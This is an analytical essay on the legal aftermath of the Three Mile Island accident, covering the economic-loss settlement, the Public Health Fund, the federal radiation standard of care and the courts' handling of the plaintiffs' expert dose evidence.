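The defendants agreed to pay $25 million even though they had a good chance of winning on the law. They did not explain why, so their reasons can only be inferred, but several seem likely. This was the first major accident to test parts of the Price-Anderson Act, and the defendants could not be certain that a court would treat it like an ordinary fire or explosion. A trial would have put the companies' mistakes before a local jury, and the plaintiffs also wanted punitive damages. Several of the original suits had demanded $560 million. If the insurers saw even a one-in-five chance of losing their whole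 $140 million layer, their expected loss from that risk alone was $28 million, more than the settlement.

The settlement also avoided thousands of separate disputes, since it bound every class member who did not opt out. Litigation on this scale is expensive even for the winner. *The Price-Anderson Act - Crossing the Bridge to the Next Century* (Bailey, Blake and colleagues, 1998), an earlier report to Congress, records that by the end of 1997 the insurers had paid $41.7 million to claimants over Three Mile Island and another $28 million in expenses. Most of the expenses probably came from the injury litigation, which lasted much longer, but the figure gives an idea of what contesting the economic claims might have cost.

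Channelling probably also made it easier to settle, because the owners, the designer and the builders did not first have to agree on how much each would pay.

### The terms of the Public Health Fund

The Public Health Fund was an unusual thing to get from a lawsuit about lost money. It paid nothing to individuals. Three Mile Island Public Health Fund's *The First Two Years* (1984), a report by the Fund's administrators to the court and the public, describes it as resembling a trust for everyone living or working within 25 miles of the reactor, with the court as trustee. The agreement allowed the administrators to spend the $5 million on five things:

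- better monitoring of radiation releases from the plant
- studies of the accident's possible effects on health
- public education about cancer, radiation and evacuation, or anything else that might reduce stress
- plans for evacuating or helping people within 25 miles
- general research into low-level radiation and human health

Berger administered the Fund from his law firm in Philadelphia, and Rambo had to approve every payment. Karl Morgan, who had run the radiation protection division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, chaired a board of scientists that advised them.

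Both sides expected the health research to be contentious, because the plaintiffs' lawyers were choosing studies whose results might matter in the injury cases. The agreement therefore provided for an independent scientific adviser, initially Baruch Blumberg. General research on low-level radiation needed the consent of either the adviser or the insurers' lawyers. Studies of the accident's health effects needed the same consent unless an advisory panel set up by the governor had approved them. The insurers therefore could not block a study that the adviser supported.

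Members of the public could write to the court or file petitions, and the administrators held meetings in Middletown. In 1986, Three Mile Island Alert and some local politicians asked the court to remove the administrators, alleging nepotism and poor communication with the community, but the court refused.

The Fund was also small for its purposes. Its administrators warned that either monitoring or emergency planning alone could use up practically all of the money, and they spent part of it on research into the accident's health effects.

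### The rule against pure economic loss

Rambo had doubted the class members' rights because courts generally do not compensate pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant's own person or property. If a careless driver breaks a shopkeeper's leg, the shopkeeper can claim lost earnings as well as medical bills. But if the crash only blocks the road and keeps customers away, the shopkeeper usually cannot claim even the same amount of lost earnings.

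The rule matters after a near-catastrophe because people flee, businesses close and governments mobilise even though the accident does very little physical damage outside the plant. Pennsylvania and its local governments tested the rule. The state sued the plant's owners, designers and builders in 1981, and two townships, Susquehanna and Lower Swatara, sued the same companies on behalf of all local public bodies within 100 miles. They wanted repayment for overtime, emergency supplies, wages paid to staff who had stayed away, and other response costs. Local bodies' first requests to the insurers had been modest. Harrisburg asked for $4,652.59, Derry Township for $13,900.69, and the Hershey Volunteer Fire Company for $31 for petrol.

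In August 1982, Judge Rambo rejected every claim in *In Re TMI Litigation Governmental Entities Claims* (Rambo, 1982) by summary judgment, before either side had gathered evidence. Some of her reasons applied only to governments. Courts in other states had refused to let towns recover the cost of fighting carelessly started fires unless a statute allowed it. The main exception was for a government protecting its own property.

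The state argued that nuclear accidents were a special case because Congress had wanted the industry, its insurers and the federal government to pay for off-site damage. Rambo found that Congress had been concerned with injured individuals and damaged property, and had said nothing about governments' expenses. Pennsylvania's own emergency law covered nuclear accidents but gave the state no right to recover what it spent on them. She observed that local taxpayers have traditionally paid for the response to dam collapses, chemical tanker derailments and refinery fires, and said a legislature should decide whether nuclear companies ought to pay instead.

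Her other objection, that these were pure economic losses, would have applied equally to most of the class members who had settled. Pennsylvania judges had earlier rejected a claim by the manager of a professional boxer, who lost his share of the expected prize money when the boxer was hurt on a bus. Rambo quoted a 1946 Ohio decision about a gas explosion. The court reasoned that if workers could recover wages lost because the explosion had closed their factory, liability would have no clear limit, since the factory's suppliers, the power company that sold it electricity, the contractor waiting to paint it, the salesman who sold its goods and the restaurant where its workers ate could recover their losses too.

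The governments also argued that the companies should be strictly liable because nuclear power was abnormally dangerous. Rambo replied that even strict liability covers only harm to people, land or movable property, and economic loss that results from such harm.

The worry about unlimited liability is convincing for an ordinary industry but weaker for a nuclear plant, because the Price-Anderson Act already capped the total. The state and its municipalities were also a limited group with documented costs. But allowing their claims would have made it harder to refuse those of the restaurant or the painting contractor. A judge also cannot tell from a cap which losses should count towards it, so Rambo's strongest point is that the choice should be left to legislators.

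### The appeal by Pennsylvania and the townships

The Third Circuit partly revived the suits in 1983. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. General Public Utilities Corp*, VanArtsdalen (1983), a district judge sitting temporarily with the appeals court, wrote that Rambo had decided too early, because the case raised important and unusual issues and she had almost no facts beyond those alleged in the complaints. He wrote that the governments should have had a chance to show that nuclear accidents differ from other industrial emergencies, and that a Pennsylvania court would therefore treat their costs differently.

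The state and the townships also argued on appeal that radioactive material had drifted into public buildings and made them temporarily unsafe, which offered a possible way around the rule. If they could prove this, their losses, including the wages of employees who had stayed away, might count as the result of physical harm to their own property. VanArtsdalen let them try but gave no opinion on whether the theory would succeed. He pointed out that the Act's definition of a nuclear incident includes loss of the use of property.

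VanArtsdalen also wanted more facts about the lost work. Some public employees had stayed home on full pay while others worked overtime to cover for them. Nobody had established whether the absent employees were following official advice or deciding for themselves, or whether their employers had to pay them. He let the townships argue that they had spent some of the money protecting their own buildings.

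The townships claimed that the accident had reduced their property tax revenue, but they dropped the claim after a county official swore that the revenue had risen in both townships.

The plaintiffs had also called the plant a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the public, and asked for an order to end the danger. Rambo had ruled that only the NRC and the U.S. Attorney General could enforce the federal law on nuclear safety. VanArtsdalen agreed. He added that private parties could not use state nuisance law to stop a licensed plant on safety grounds, because the Supreme Court had just confirmed that the federal government has complete control over nuclear safety. He also declined to create a new federal right to damages for nuisance, since Congress had left liability to the states.

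The courts would consider compensation for the emergency but would not order the company to prevent another. The Public Health Fund could pay for radiation monitoring and evacuation plans only because the defendants had agreed to it.

It is unclear how the remaining government claims ended, but the insurers cannot have paid much for them. Bailey and colleagues record $41.7 million paid to claimants by the end of 1997. The class settlement accounts for $25 million of that and the first payments to evacuees for about $1.3 million, which leaves about $15.4 million. The owners and builders also settled injury suits for more than $14 million in this period. If the insurers covered those settlements, little more than $1 million remains for every other claim.

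By the same arithmetic, insurers can have paid only a small fraction of the $110 million in claims for lower property values and lost business that, according to Three Mile Island Alert, they had not paid by March 1985. This is true whether or not the claimants included businesses outside the class, such as the 72 tourist firms still suing in 1990. The quick payments and the settlement dealt with the simple losses, but a large amount of alleged loss apparently went uncompensated.

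### The operator's own losses

GPU lost far more than any outside claimant. Three Mile Island Alert puts the cost of removing the damaged fuel at $987 million. GPU's $560 million in insurance money covered little more than half of that. The $987 million excludes the value of the reactor, which had been in service for only about 90 days.

GPU tried to recover some of the difference from the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox. It sued in March 1980, the trial began in November 1982, and the parties settled on 24 January 1983, before a verdict. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983), Babcock & Wilcox agreed to give GPU rebates of up to $37 million on equipment and services bought over the next ten years, and GPU agreed to put the money towards the clean-up. The newspaper puts the claim at $4 billion. Three Mile Island Alert puts it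 at $500 million when GPU first sued, and gives $4 billion as the amount of GPU's suit against the NRC. GPU may have raised its demand against Babcock & Wilcox, or somebody may have confused the two suits.

Even the full $37 million was a poor settlement, at less than 1 per cent of $4 billion or about 7 per cent of $500 million. It would have covered under 4 per cent of the cost of removing the fuel, and GPU could collect it only by continuing to buy from the company it blamed for the accident.

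Unlike the residents, GPU could easily show harm, because the accident had wrecked its reactor. Fault was harder to prove, because GPU's own operators had missed the open valve and cut back the emergency cooling water. A court could therefore have blamed GPU for much of its loss. That probably lowered the value of its claim, though neither company gave its reasons for settling.

In its suit against the NRC, GPU accepted that the reactor had hazards and design defects but complained that the regulator had failed to warn it about them properly. In September 1984 the Third Circuit held that the discretionary function exception barred the suit, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *General Pub. Utils. Corp. v. United States* (1984). Nobody can sue the U.S. government without its consent. Congress has consented to many negligence suits, but not to suits over decisions that involve judgement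 about public policy, and the exception protects such decisions even if an official used that judgement badly. The court could therefore reject GPU's claim without a trial to decide whether the NRC had been careless.

GPU could collect little from the designer and nothing from the regulator, so it turned to its customers. *PaPUC approves GPU rate settlement*, an article in the trade magazine *Electric Light & Power*, describes a deal with Pennsylvania's utility regulator to help finance the clean-up through a series of rate increases, which could reach $187.2 million. Once the undamaged reactor restarted, GPU also had to set aside revenue from it to decontaminate the damaged one. According to Three Mile Island Alert, the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 1995 that the company could charge customers for the accident. People near the plant who received settlement payments could therefore also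 be helping to pay for the clean-up through their electricity bills.

### The criminal case

The government also punished the plant's operator, GPU's subsidiary Metropolitan Edison, for its conduct before the accident. In May 1979 Harold Hartman, a former control room operator, told NRC investigators that the company had spent months falsifying tests of how much cooling water was leaking from the reactor's main circuit. He said that at least two managers knew.

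According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, the investigators did not follow this up at first, and the NRC did not refer it to the Justice Department until April 1980. A federal indictment in November 1983 accused the company of falsifying the test results and destroying documents, and the company was convicted in February 1984. The group calls this the first criminal conviction of a nuclear utility for violating the Atomic Energy Act.

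The NRC had already fined Metropolitan Edison $155,000 over the accident itself, the most the law then allowed. The company denied the charges but paid in December 1979. Neither the fine nor the conviction compensated anyone. Falsifying a safety test is an offence even if nothing goes wrong afterwards, and the authorities did not have to show in either case that a resident had lost money or received a dose of radiation.

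## Breach judged by a fixed release limit

The injury plaintiffs had to prove much more than the NRC did when it fined Metropolitan Edison, beginning with a breach of the standard of care. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, but here the judges applied two numerical limits on how much radiation could leave the plant. The operators' mistakes were therefore irrelevant to breach, though they could still matter to the claim for punitive damages.

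### Federal law in place of Pennsylvania law

The public liability action takes its rules from state law, unless that law is inconsistent with section 2210, which contains the main Price-Anderson provisions. On a plain reading, a jury would judge the companies by Pennsylvania's negligence law, but the Third Circuit had said in 1991 that federal law determined their duty. The court reasoned that a stricter state standard would discourage nuclear power and a more lenient one would undercut federal safety efforts.

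The companies then asked for summary judgment, arguing that they had breached no duty. The plaintiffs argued that the 1991 remarks were an aside and did not bind the trial court. Rambo disagreed in February 1994. She thought that a jury's verdict works much like a regulation, because companies change their conduct to avoid further liability, and that states barred from regulating nuclear safety directly should not do it through juries.

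The main obstacle to this view was *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, a 1984 decision in which the Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under Oklahoma law after plutonium contaminated a nuclear worker and her apartment. The justices acknowledged a tension between exclusive federal control of safety and state damages awards, but said that Congress had chosen to tolerate it. Rambo read the decision as covering only damages, because the justices had not discussed what standard of care the company owed.

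On appeal in 1995, the Third Circuit treated the issue as already settled. Judge Scirica, who wrote the opinion, had been less sure in 1991, when he thought the court did not need to discuss the standard of care. He observed that if Congress allowed strict liability, it had arguably also allowed standards of care stricter than the federal rules.

Federal appeals courts now disagree about this. Writing for the Eighth Circuit in *Nikki Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation*, Arnold (2024) held that two sisters who blame their cancers on radioactive waste near a Missouri creek could rely on the state's standards of care. He reasoned that state law gives way only to section 2210, and the companies could find nothing in that section about dose limits. He added that the NRC had said in 1986 that it did not regard compliance with its rules as a safe harbour from state liability.

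The federal government thinks Arnold was wrong. Sauer, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, told the Supreme Court that Congress had replaced the state claims with a federal one and borrowed state law only to fill gaps. State law could supply the general elements of negligence, but not a competing rule about how much radiation is safe. They still advised the justices to wait, partly because nobody had established whether the Missouri and federal standards differed. The justices declined the case on 18 May 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination* (2026).

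*Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corp., Brooding Federal Interests, and Problems of Preemption*, a comment published on the *Columbia Law Review*'s website, agrees with Arnold and counts five appeals courts against him. Sauer and colleagues count only three, the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, because they think the other two never ruled on the point.

Arnold's reading fits the statute's wording better, while the government's gives the industry a single national standard. For now, juries in Missouri, but not those in Pennsylvania, may be able to consider whether a nuclear company skipped a sensible precaution.

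### The rules in force in 1979

Once federal law supplied the standard, the courts had to choose among three possible rules, all in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Section 20.105 covered radiation reaching the public from sources at the plant. A company could propose its own limits, which the NRC would approve if nobody was likely to receive more than 0.5 rem in a year. Otherwise, the company had to keep radiation outside the site low enough that a person who stayed there continuously would receive less than 2 millirem in any hour and less than 100 millirem in any week.

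Section 20.106 covered radioactive material that left the site in air or water. A table set a maximum concentration for each of more than 100 isotopes. The limits applied at the site boundary or at the mouth of the stack or pipe. Companies could average their releases over up to a year.

The third rule was ALARA, under which companies were to make every reasonable effort to keep radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable". What counted as reasonable depended on available technology, the cost of improvements compared with their benefit to health and safety, and the public interest in using atomic energy. In 1975 the NRC added numerical design guides, known as Appendix I, for the radioactive material that reactors release. A plant that met the guides had satisfied ALARA.

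The guides were far stricter than the limits in sections 20.105 and 20.106. *Regulating the Standard of Care Owed to the Public During an Emergency* (Aamodt, 1995), a law journal comment written while the appeal was pending, reports that a typical plant released only 1 or 2 per cent of what the limits allowed. Such a plant could release fifty times its usual amount without exceeding them. The parties agreed that a company was not liable for releases below the guides, but disagreed about liability for releases between the guides and the limits.

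### The trial court's three levels

Under Rambo's standard, a company that kept its releases below the Appendix I guides was not liable, and one that exceeded section 20.106 was in breach. Between those limits, Rambo applied ALARA, so a company was in breach if the plaintiffs could show that it had not used its best efforts to reduce the release. The Third Circuit later removed this middle level.

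| Release of radioactive material | Rambo, 1994 | Third Circuit, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the Appendix I guides | No breach | No breach |
| Between the guides and the section 20.106 limits | Breach if the company did not use its best efforts | No breach |
| Above the section 20.106 limits | Breach | Breach |

Appendix I had no equivalent figures for direct radiation, so Rambo treated exceeding the limits in section 20.105 as a breach. Staying within those limits was also a breach if the defendants had not made reasonable efforts to reduce the radiation further.

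The judge acknowledged that the middle level was "essentially" a negligence standard. A jury would have heard what measures the company could have taken, what they would have cost and how much radiation they would have kept in. Confusingly, her formal order named only sections 20.105 and 20.106 as the standard of care.

Rambo denied the companies summary judgment because the two sides' experts disagreed about how much radiation had escaped. Both sides objected to her three levels, and she sent the issue to the Third Circuit before going further.

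### Why the Third Circuit kept only the limits

Scirica began with the wording of the rules. Sections 20.105 and 20.106 set maximum levels under the heading "Permissible Doses, Levels, and Concentrations". By contrast, the NRC had written that the Appendix I guides "are not to be construed as radiation protection standards", and had expressly let plants keep operating above the guides if they stayed within section 20.106.

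This argument is weaker than Scirica made it sound. The NRC's disclaimer covers the numerical guides, but the plaintiffs were relying on the general duty to make every reasonable effort. That duty appeared alongside the limits in the part of the regulations entitled "Standards for Protection Against Radiation". But the NRC had written that companies "should" make the effort "in addition to complying with the requirements", which suggests that it did not see the effort as a requirement. Scirica conceded in a footnote that the regulatory history was ambiguous. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency said that, in recommending ALARA for workers, it took no view on whether ALARA should be a duty of care in lawsuits.

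Scirica also deferred to the regulators' expertise. In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had explained that it would have set the limits lower if that had been practical, and that it believed considerably higher limits would not have been too dangerous. The commission had therefore already weighed safety against practicality, and Scirica saw no reason for a jury to do it again.

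In 1991 the NRC cut the annual limit for a member of the public from 0.5 rem to 0.1 rem. Britain then allowed 0.05 rem and Germany 0.03. The court applied the 1979 limits because the companies had to follow those at the time of the accident.

The last objection was that jurors applying ALARA would be deciding how much radiation was acceptable and whether a plant's safety procedures were good enough, which Congress had reserved for the federal government. They would also decide "case by case and plant by plant", so a company acting in good faith could still be liable under a standard it could not have known in advance. The companies accepted that the NRC could go on citing plants for failing to meet ALARA.

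The plaintiffs also argued that the limits applied only to normal operation, not to accidents. Scirica found nothing in the rules to support this. The NRC had said in 1991 that the normal dose limits should remain the main guide in an emergency, and he gave that view some weight.

In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) proposed replacing ALARA while keeping the existing dose limits. It was responding to an executive order to reconsider ALARA and the no-threshold assumption about cancer risk on which ALARA rests. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove "unnecessary ambiguity" (American Nuclear Society, *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*). Scirica made much the same complaint. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* defends ALARA on the ground that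 no level of exposure is safe. If the NRC adopts the rule, future plaintiffs will find it even harder to argue that federal law requires more than staying within the limits.

### Breach at the boundary

The Third Circuit also had to decide where a release must exceed the limits to count as a breach. The companies admitted that concentrations at the site boundary had exceeded the limits in section 20.106. But according to their evidence, radiation exceeded federal levels only at Three Mile Island itself, part of the Susquehanna River and some uninhabited islands. They argued that a company breaches its duty to a particular plaintiff only if too much radiation reaches the place where that plaintiff is.

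Rambo had rejected this, and the Third Circuit agreed. Section 20.105 prohibited levels that would give someone too high a dose "if" that person were continuously present, so a breach did not require anyone to be there. Section 20.106 applied at the boundary, whether or not anyone was there. Scirica compared the rules to pollution laws, under which a company can owe a penalty for a discharge that injures no one. The NRC's fine for the accident was an example.

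The companies warned that this would force them to stand trial on thousands of meritless claims. Scirica replied that the need to prove exposure, injury and causation would filter those out. Plaintiffs had to prove exposure above the normal background level, though not above the federal limits. The companies could still ask for summary judgment on any of these points.

Exceeding the limit in either section was enough, so the companies' admission about section 20.106 established a breach. They still denied exceeding the limit in section 20.105. The court's 1999 opinion, by Judge McKee, describes the concession less precisely than the 1995 opinion, which is more reliable because it quotes the companies' own brief.

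The plaintiffs therefore lost the argument over ALARA but still won on breach. Other courts have required more of plaintiffs. Guttman (2002), in *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization*, describes *Roberts v. Florida Power & Light*, in which a former nuclear plant worker with terminal cancer accused the company of exposing him to more radiation than necessary and failing to warn him. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case because he had not alleged that his own dose exceeded the federal limit. The Third Circuit did not require the people living near Three Mile Island to show that their own doses exceeded the limit to prove breach.

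Under the boundary rule, a company can be in breach even if the accident injures nobody, which removes one of the usual difficulties of suing over a near-catastrophe. But there is no breach unless something crosses the boundary. If the plant had kept all its gases and contaminated water inside, the companies would have met the federal standard of care even though nearly half the core melted.

### What a fixed limit leaves out

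Aamodt urged the Third Circuit not to use the limits, predicting that they would produce unfair results. A company would not be liable for a release within the limits, however reckless it had been, but would be in breach if it exceeded them, even if it had done everything possible to protect the public. In either case, the company's conduct would not help the jury decide whether there was a breach, although negligence is supposed to be based on fault.

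Aamodt preferred a standard that combined ALARA with the plant's own emergency plan. By his account of the official investigations, conditions called for a site emergency at 4:30 on the first morning, but the company did not declare one until 6:55. It declared a general emergency at 7:24, and the public received no warning until the third day. Aamodt thought an early warning might have prevented all of the exposures the plaintiffs alleged. That is speculative, since the size of those exposures was in dispute. Still, juries in negligence cases routinely consider this kind of delay, whereas under the release limits it was irrelevant to breach.

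Aamodt also thought juries could apply ALARA. In a British case, a jury had convicted British Nuclear Fuels of failing to keep its radioactive releases as low as reasonably achievable, without evidence that it had exceeded a numerical limit. This is a fair answer to the complaint that ALARA is too vague to apply, but it doesn't answer Scirica's other worry, because two juries could hear the same evidence and set different levels.

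Guttman suggested a compromise in which state standards would apply unless they conflicted with the federal limits. It is hard to decide what counts as a conflict. A duty to warn the neighbours promptly would not conflict with a limit on releases, but a duty to keep releases at a tenth of the limit arguably would.

Scirica left the company's conduct to the regulator, the NRC, which had little power to punish in 1979. NRC staff had wanted to fine the company $725,000, nearly five times the legal maximum. Even that fine would not have mattered much to a company facing a clean-up bill of nearly a billion dollars.

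The limits also do not account for how much worse the accident could have been. The Atomic Energy Commission was considering exposure when it balanced safety against practicality in 1960. Under an exposure limit, a small leak counts the same whether the plant is otherwise sound or its core is melting. Comparing the leak with the limit does not show whether a cheap repair would have prevented both the leak and a much larger disaster.

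### The Hand formula with and without the catastrophe

The Hand formula compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2020) apply the formula to nuclear engineering in *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety*. They note that a company that keeps its releases within the federal limits may have breached no duty, so a court may never make the comparison.

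The comparison can depend entirely on whether the court counts the disaster that did not happen. Suppose a company could spend $2 million on a better valve. Without it, there is a 1 in 100 chance of an ordinary accident costing $50 million, and a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The valve would prevent both.

| Harm | Probability | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
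|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | 1 in 100 | $50 million | $500,000 |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 million |
| Both | | | $10.5 million |

If the court counts only the ordinary accident, the valve costs four times as much as the harm it would be expected to prevent, and the company was entitled to do without it. If the court also counts the catastrophe, the expected harm is more than five times the price of the valve, and the same decision was negligent.

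The finding also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. In this example, the catastrophe changes the finding if its probability is greater than about 1 in 67,000. Experts who agreed about everything else could easily disagree about whether such a rare event was more likely than that.

The company's own calculation might differ if its liability for a catastrophe stopped at $560 million, the Price-Anderson ceiling in 1979. A 1 in 10,000 chance of owing that much would add only $56,000 to its expected liability, bringing the total to $556,000, so the company would save money by not buying the valve. Wortman and colleagues argue more generally that a profit-maximising company has no economic incentive to take precautions that don't add to its profit. They see regulation as the way to protect the neighbours.

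A defendant could argue that the catastrophe should not count, because someone with a tumour from a small release has suffered from the ordinary risk, and the catastrophe injured nobody. This argument has some support, since courts adopting a regulation as the standard of care ask whether it was meant to guard against the particular hazard that caused the harm.

The argument for counting it seems stronger, because the company decided about the valve before anyone knew which accident would happen, and the $2 million would have protected against both. Comparing the full price with only part of the benefit makes the precaution look less worthwhile than it was.

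The Three Mile Island courts never had to make this choice, because the release had exceeded the limits in section 20.106. That was a breach under the Third Circuit's rule and would also have been one under Rambo's three levels, so no judge or jury needed to weigh the cost of any precaution. A court would find the choice harder to avoid where no regulator had set a numerical limit, as in a claim against an AI developer. The remaining issues for the people living near Three Mile Island were how much radiation had reached them and whether it had made them ill.

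## Expert evidence of radiation dose in the ten test cases

Nobody disputed that the ten test plaintiffs had developed tumours. Three had leukaemia, two had thyroid cancer and one had a benign thyroid tumour. The others had cancer of the breast, ovary, bladder or leg bone. Four of the ten had died, and their estates continued the claims. All ten blamed gamma rays from the xenon, krypton and radioactive iodine that had escaped from the plant. To prove this, they had to show that they had received a large enough dose.

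### Why they argued for 10 rem

Each plaintiff had to show that radiation from the accident was more likely than not the cause of the tumour. Any dose above background met the Third Circuit's separate requirement of exposure, but a small dose could not prove causation. If a release adds one cancer to every hundred that would have happened anyway, the chance that it caused any one patient's cancer is only 1 in 101. The chance exceeds one-half only if the extra cancers outnumber those that would have happened anyway. The official doses, all below 0.1 rem, were too low for any plaintiff to come close to that threshold.

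Rambo (1996) wrote in *In Re TMI Litigation Consolidated Proceedings*, when she granted summary judgment, that scientists agreed nobody had yet shown a relationship between dose and cancer below 10 rem, so they could only extrapolate from higher doses. Biological signs of exposure, such as damaged chromosomes, also became less useful below about that level.

The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that each of the ten had received at least 10 rem, over a hundred times the official maximum. The judges in the Third Circuit's *In re TMI Litigation* (1999) thought the lawyers might have chosen this claim because they trusted their biological evidence, which they said proved local doses above 100 rem. A 1984 review for the Public Health Fund had also encouraged them. It called the official attempts to calculate individual doses seriously flawed, and the plaintiffs' experts carried out many of the tests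 it recommended.

Once the plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen 10 rem as the dose, they had to prove it, even though that dose would not have won the case by itself. It was roughly the lowest dose at which researchers had detected any extra cancers, but each plaintiff had to show that radiation had probably caused their own cancer.

### Two ways to estimate a past dose

Rambo took her framework from a 1995 handbook on dose reconstruction by the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. Dose reconstruction starts with the source term, meaning how much of each radioactive material escaped and when. The next step is to trace the material through air, water, soil and food to the places where people were. Both steps are needed to calculate what dose those people received and how likely it was to make them ill. The handbook also calls for an estimate of the uncertainty and recommends measurements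 made at the time over models.

John Daniel, a nuclear engineer and one of the companies' experts, used plant records to build a timeline of the accident. He calculated that about 17 million curies of noble gases reached the auxiliary building and that 8.6 million of those escaped outside in the first ten days. The rest stayed in tanks or went back into the reactor building. Keith Woodard, another of the companies' experts, then modelled how the gas spread, updating the wind speed and direction every fifteen minutes.

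Official investigators had already examined dosimeter readings and thousands of samples of milk, water, soil, plants and food. More than 700 people had accepted free scans for radioactive material in their bodies. A group of government specialists put the highest cumulative dose in any direction from the plant at 83 millirem.

Official estimates of the release differed. An NRC special inquiry had estimated 2.5 million curies of noble gases, less than a third of Daniel's figure. The plaintiffs could therefore reasonably question the source term, but a threefold disagreement about the release could not account for the doses they needed, which were more than a hundred times higher.

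Most of the plaintiffs' experts looked for signs of damage in trees, blood and local cancer figures, and inferred the dose that would have caused it. This is a legitimate way to check a dose estimate, and the handbook includes biological evidence for that purpose. It is much harder to use without a credible source term, because the expert must first establish that radiation caused the damage.

### The blowout theory

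The plaintiffs had to explain how an enormous release could have gone undetected, and they relied on the blowout theory of an expert named Richard Webb. Webb estimated that 106 million curies of noble gases had escaped, more than half of them during a blowout of about two and a half hours on the first afternoon. According to the theory, hydrogen blew the gases, along with iodine and caesium, out of the plant by a route that bypassed the filters. The theory also held that they formed a dense, narrow plume, which drifted between the radiation monitors and touched down on high ground where people lived.

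The theory depended on both the huge release and the narrow plume. Webb's estimate of the release was about 12 times Daniel's and 42 times the special inquiry's. If every dose had risen in proportion, the official maximum of 83 millirem would have become between 1 and 3.5 rem. Doses could have reached 10 rem only if the gas had also stayed unusually concentrated.

Webb did not testify at the hearings. After the first round, he left the companies' lawyers a voicemail withdrawing his proposed testimony. Rambo already intended to exclude it as unreliable, but she knew how much the plaintiffs' case depended on a blowout, so she let them replace him with another nuclear engineer, David Lochbaum.

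Lochbaum, the plaintiffs' witness on the source term, testified that significantly more than 10 million curies had escaped through one of the plant's steam generators in the early hours of the accident. He said he "did not believe that there was evidence of a blowout". If there had been one, he thought it had lasted minutes, though it could still have released a lot of gas. Rambo ruled that a jury could hear his testimony only if other experts first provided reliable evidence of a large release, even though those experts were supposed to be building on his testimony.

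### A plume between the monitors

Ignaz Vergeiner, a meteorologist at the University of Innsbruck who specialised in mountain weather, tried to show how the plume could have stayed narrow. He argued that a temperature inversion, in which warmer air lies above cooler air and traps it, had combined with the hills to stop the gas from rising and spreading.

The standard computer models assume that a plume spreads in a bell-shaped pattern, and Vergeiner reasonably objected that this was wrong for the weather and terrain. But he described the model he used instead as a regional one, not designed for local flows on a scale of hundreds of metres. He gave the court no evidence that other meteorologists accepted or had tested it.

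He illustrated his theory with a series of sketches, which he called a "plume movie," and a video of dye moving through a tank of water over a model landscape. He conceded that he lacked enough data to prove the details in the sketches and that the tank did not reproduce the conditions of the accident.

Vergeiner's dose estimates had a more basic problem, which was that he took the size of the release from the plaintiffs' lawyers without checking it. Their figure matched Webb's. His estimates did not fit the measurements in Middletown, the nearest town, where dosimeters recorded 9.1 millirem over the month after the accident began. Vergeiner estimated 200 millirem there in three hours on the first day, and his only real explanation for the difference was that he distrusted the dosimeters. Even his own figure for the town was just one-fiftieth of 10 rem. Rambo allowed him to describe the weather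 but excluded the rest of his testimony, and the appeal court upheld both decisions.

Other evidence of a large release came from Charles Armentrout, a physicist at the University of Southern Maine. Three days after the accident began, he and a former student set up a radiation detector on a campus roof and recorded two unusual bursts. Scientists had also detected raised levels of xenon in Albany, New York. Armentrout admitted that even if the plume did pass over New England, he could not determine from his readings how much had escaped.

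Armentrout also relied on soil from around the plant. His colleague Victor Neuwirth, a chemist, measured its radioactivity in 1994 and 1995. Armentrout assumed that the drop between the two readings came from the decay of material from the reactor, and projected it back to 1979. He calculated that a sample with 1.2 picocuries per gram in 1995 had originally contained 320,000. An outside laboratory then found that almost all the radioactivity was natural. The only reactor product was caesium-137, which Armentrout agreed could have come from nuclear weapons tests or Chernobyl, but he did not change his conclusion. Neuwirth had also found that one sample lost three-quarters of its activity in a month, which suggested natural radon.

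### Doses too high to believe

The biological evidence produced far larger doses than Vergeiner's estimate for Middletown.

| Expert | Evidence | Inferred dose |
|---|---|---|
| James Gunckel | Damaged trees; residents' accounts of reddened skin | 300 to 1,000 rem |
| Vladimir Shevchenko | Damaged trees | 200 to 1,000 rem |
| Vladimir Shevchenko | Damaged chromosomes in residents' blood | 60 to 200 rem |
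| Gennady Kozubov | Growth rings in trees | 50 to 200 rad (about the same in rem for gamma rays) |
| Bruce Molholt | White blood cells | Over 100 rem |
| Douglas Crawford-Brown | The other experts' findings | Over 100 rem |

Radiation starts to make people visibly ill at doses above about 100 rem, and a dose of around 360 rem kills half of those exposed within sixty days. The plaintiffs did not claim that anyone in the area had reported such an illness to a doctor or hospital. They needed doses of at least 10 rem to support their cancer claims, but not much more than 100 rem, or they would have to explain why so few people fell ill. Most of their experts estimated doses above that range.

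Trees were especially unsuitable for finding a dose in that range. In Shevchenko's own comparisons from Chernobyl, pines showed visible abnormalities at 200 to 400 rem and spruces died at about 1,000 rem. If radiation had damaged the trees near Three Mile Island in the same way, people living beside them should have been ill enough to need hospital treatment.

### Trees as dosimeters

Gunckel, a retired Rutgers University botanist, was an authority on how radiation affects plants. For twenty years he had helped run an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where rings of plants grew around a radioactive cobalt source and the inner rings received the highest doses. The researchers recorded how each dose affected each species.

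Near Three Mile Island, he interviewed fifteen residents about their symptoms, then searched the places they described and found more than 80 dead or dying spruces, pines and maples, some of them fifteen miles from the plant. He used the Brookhaven results to work out what dose could have caused the damage. He also concluded that five of the residents had suffered radiation burns to the skin, although he was not a doctor.

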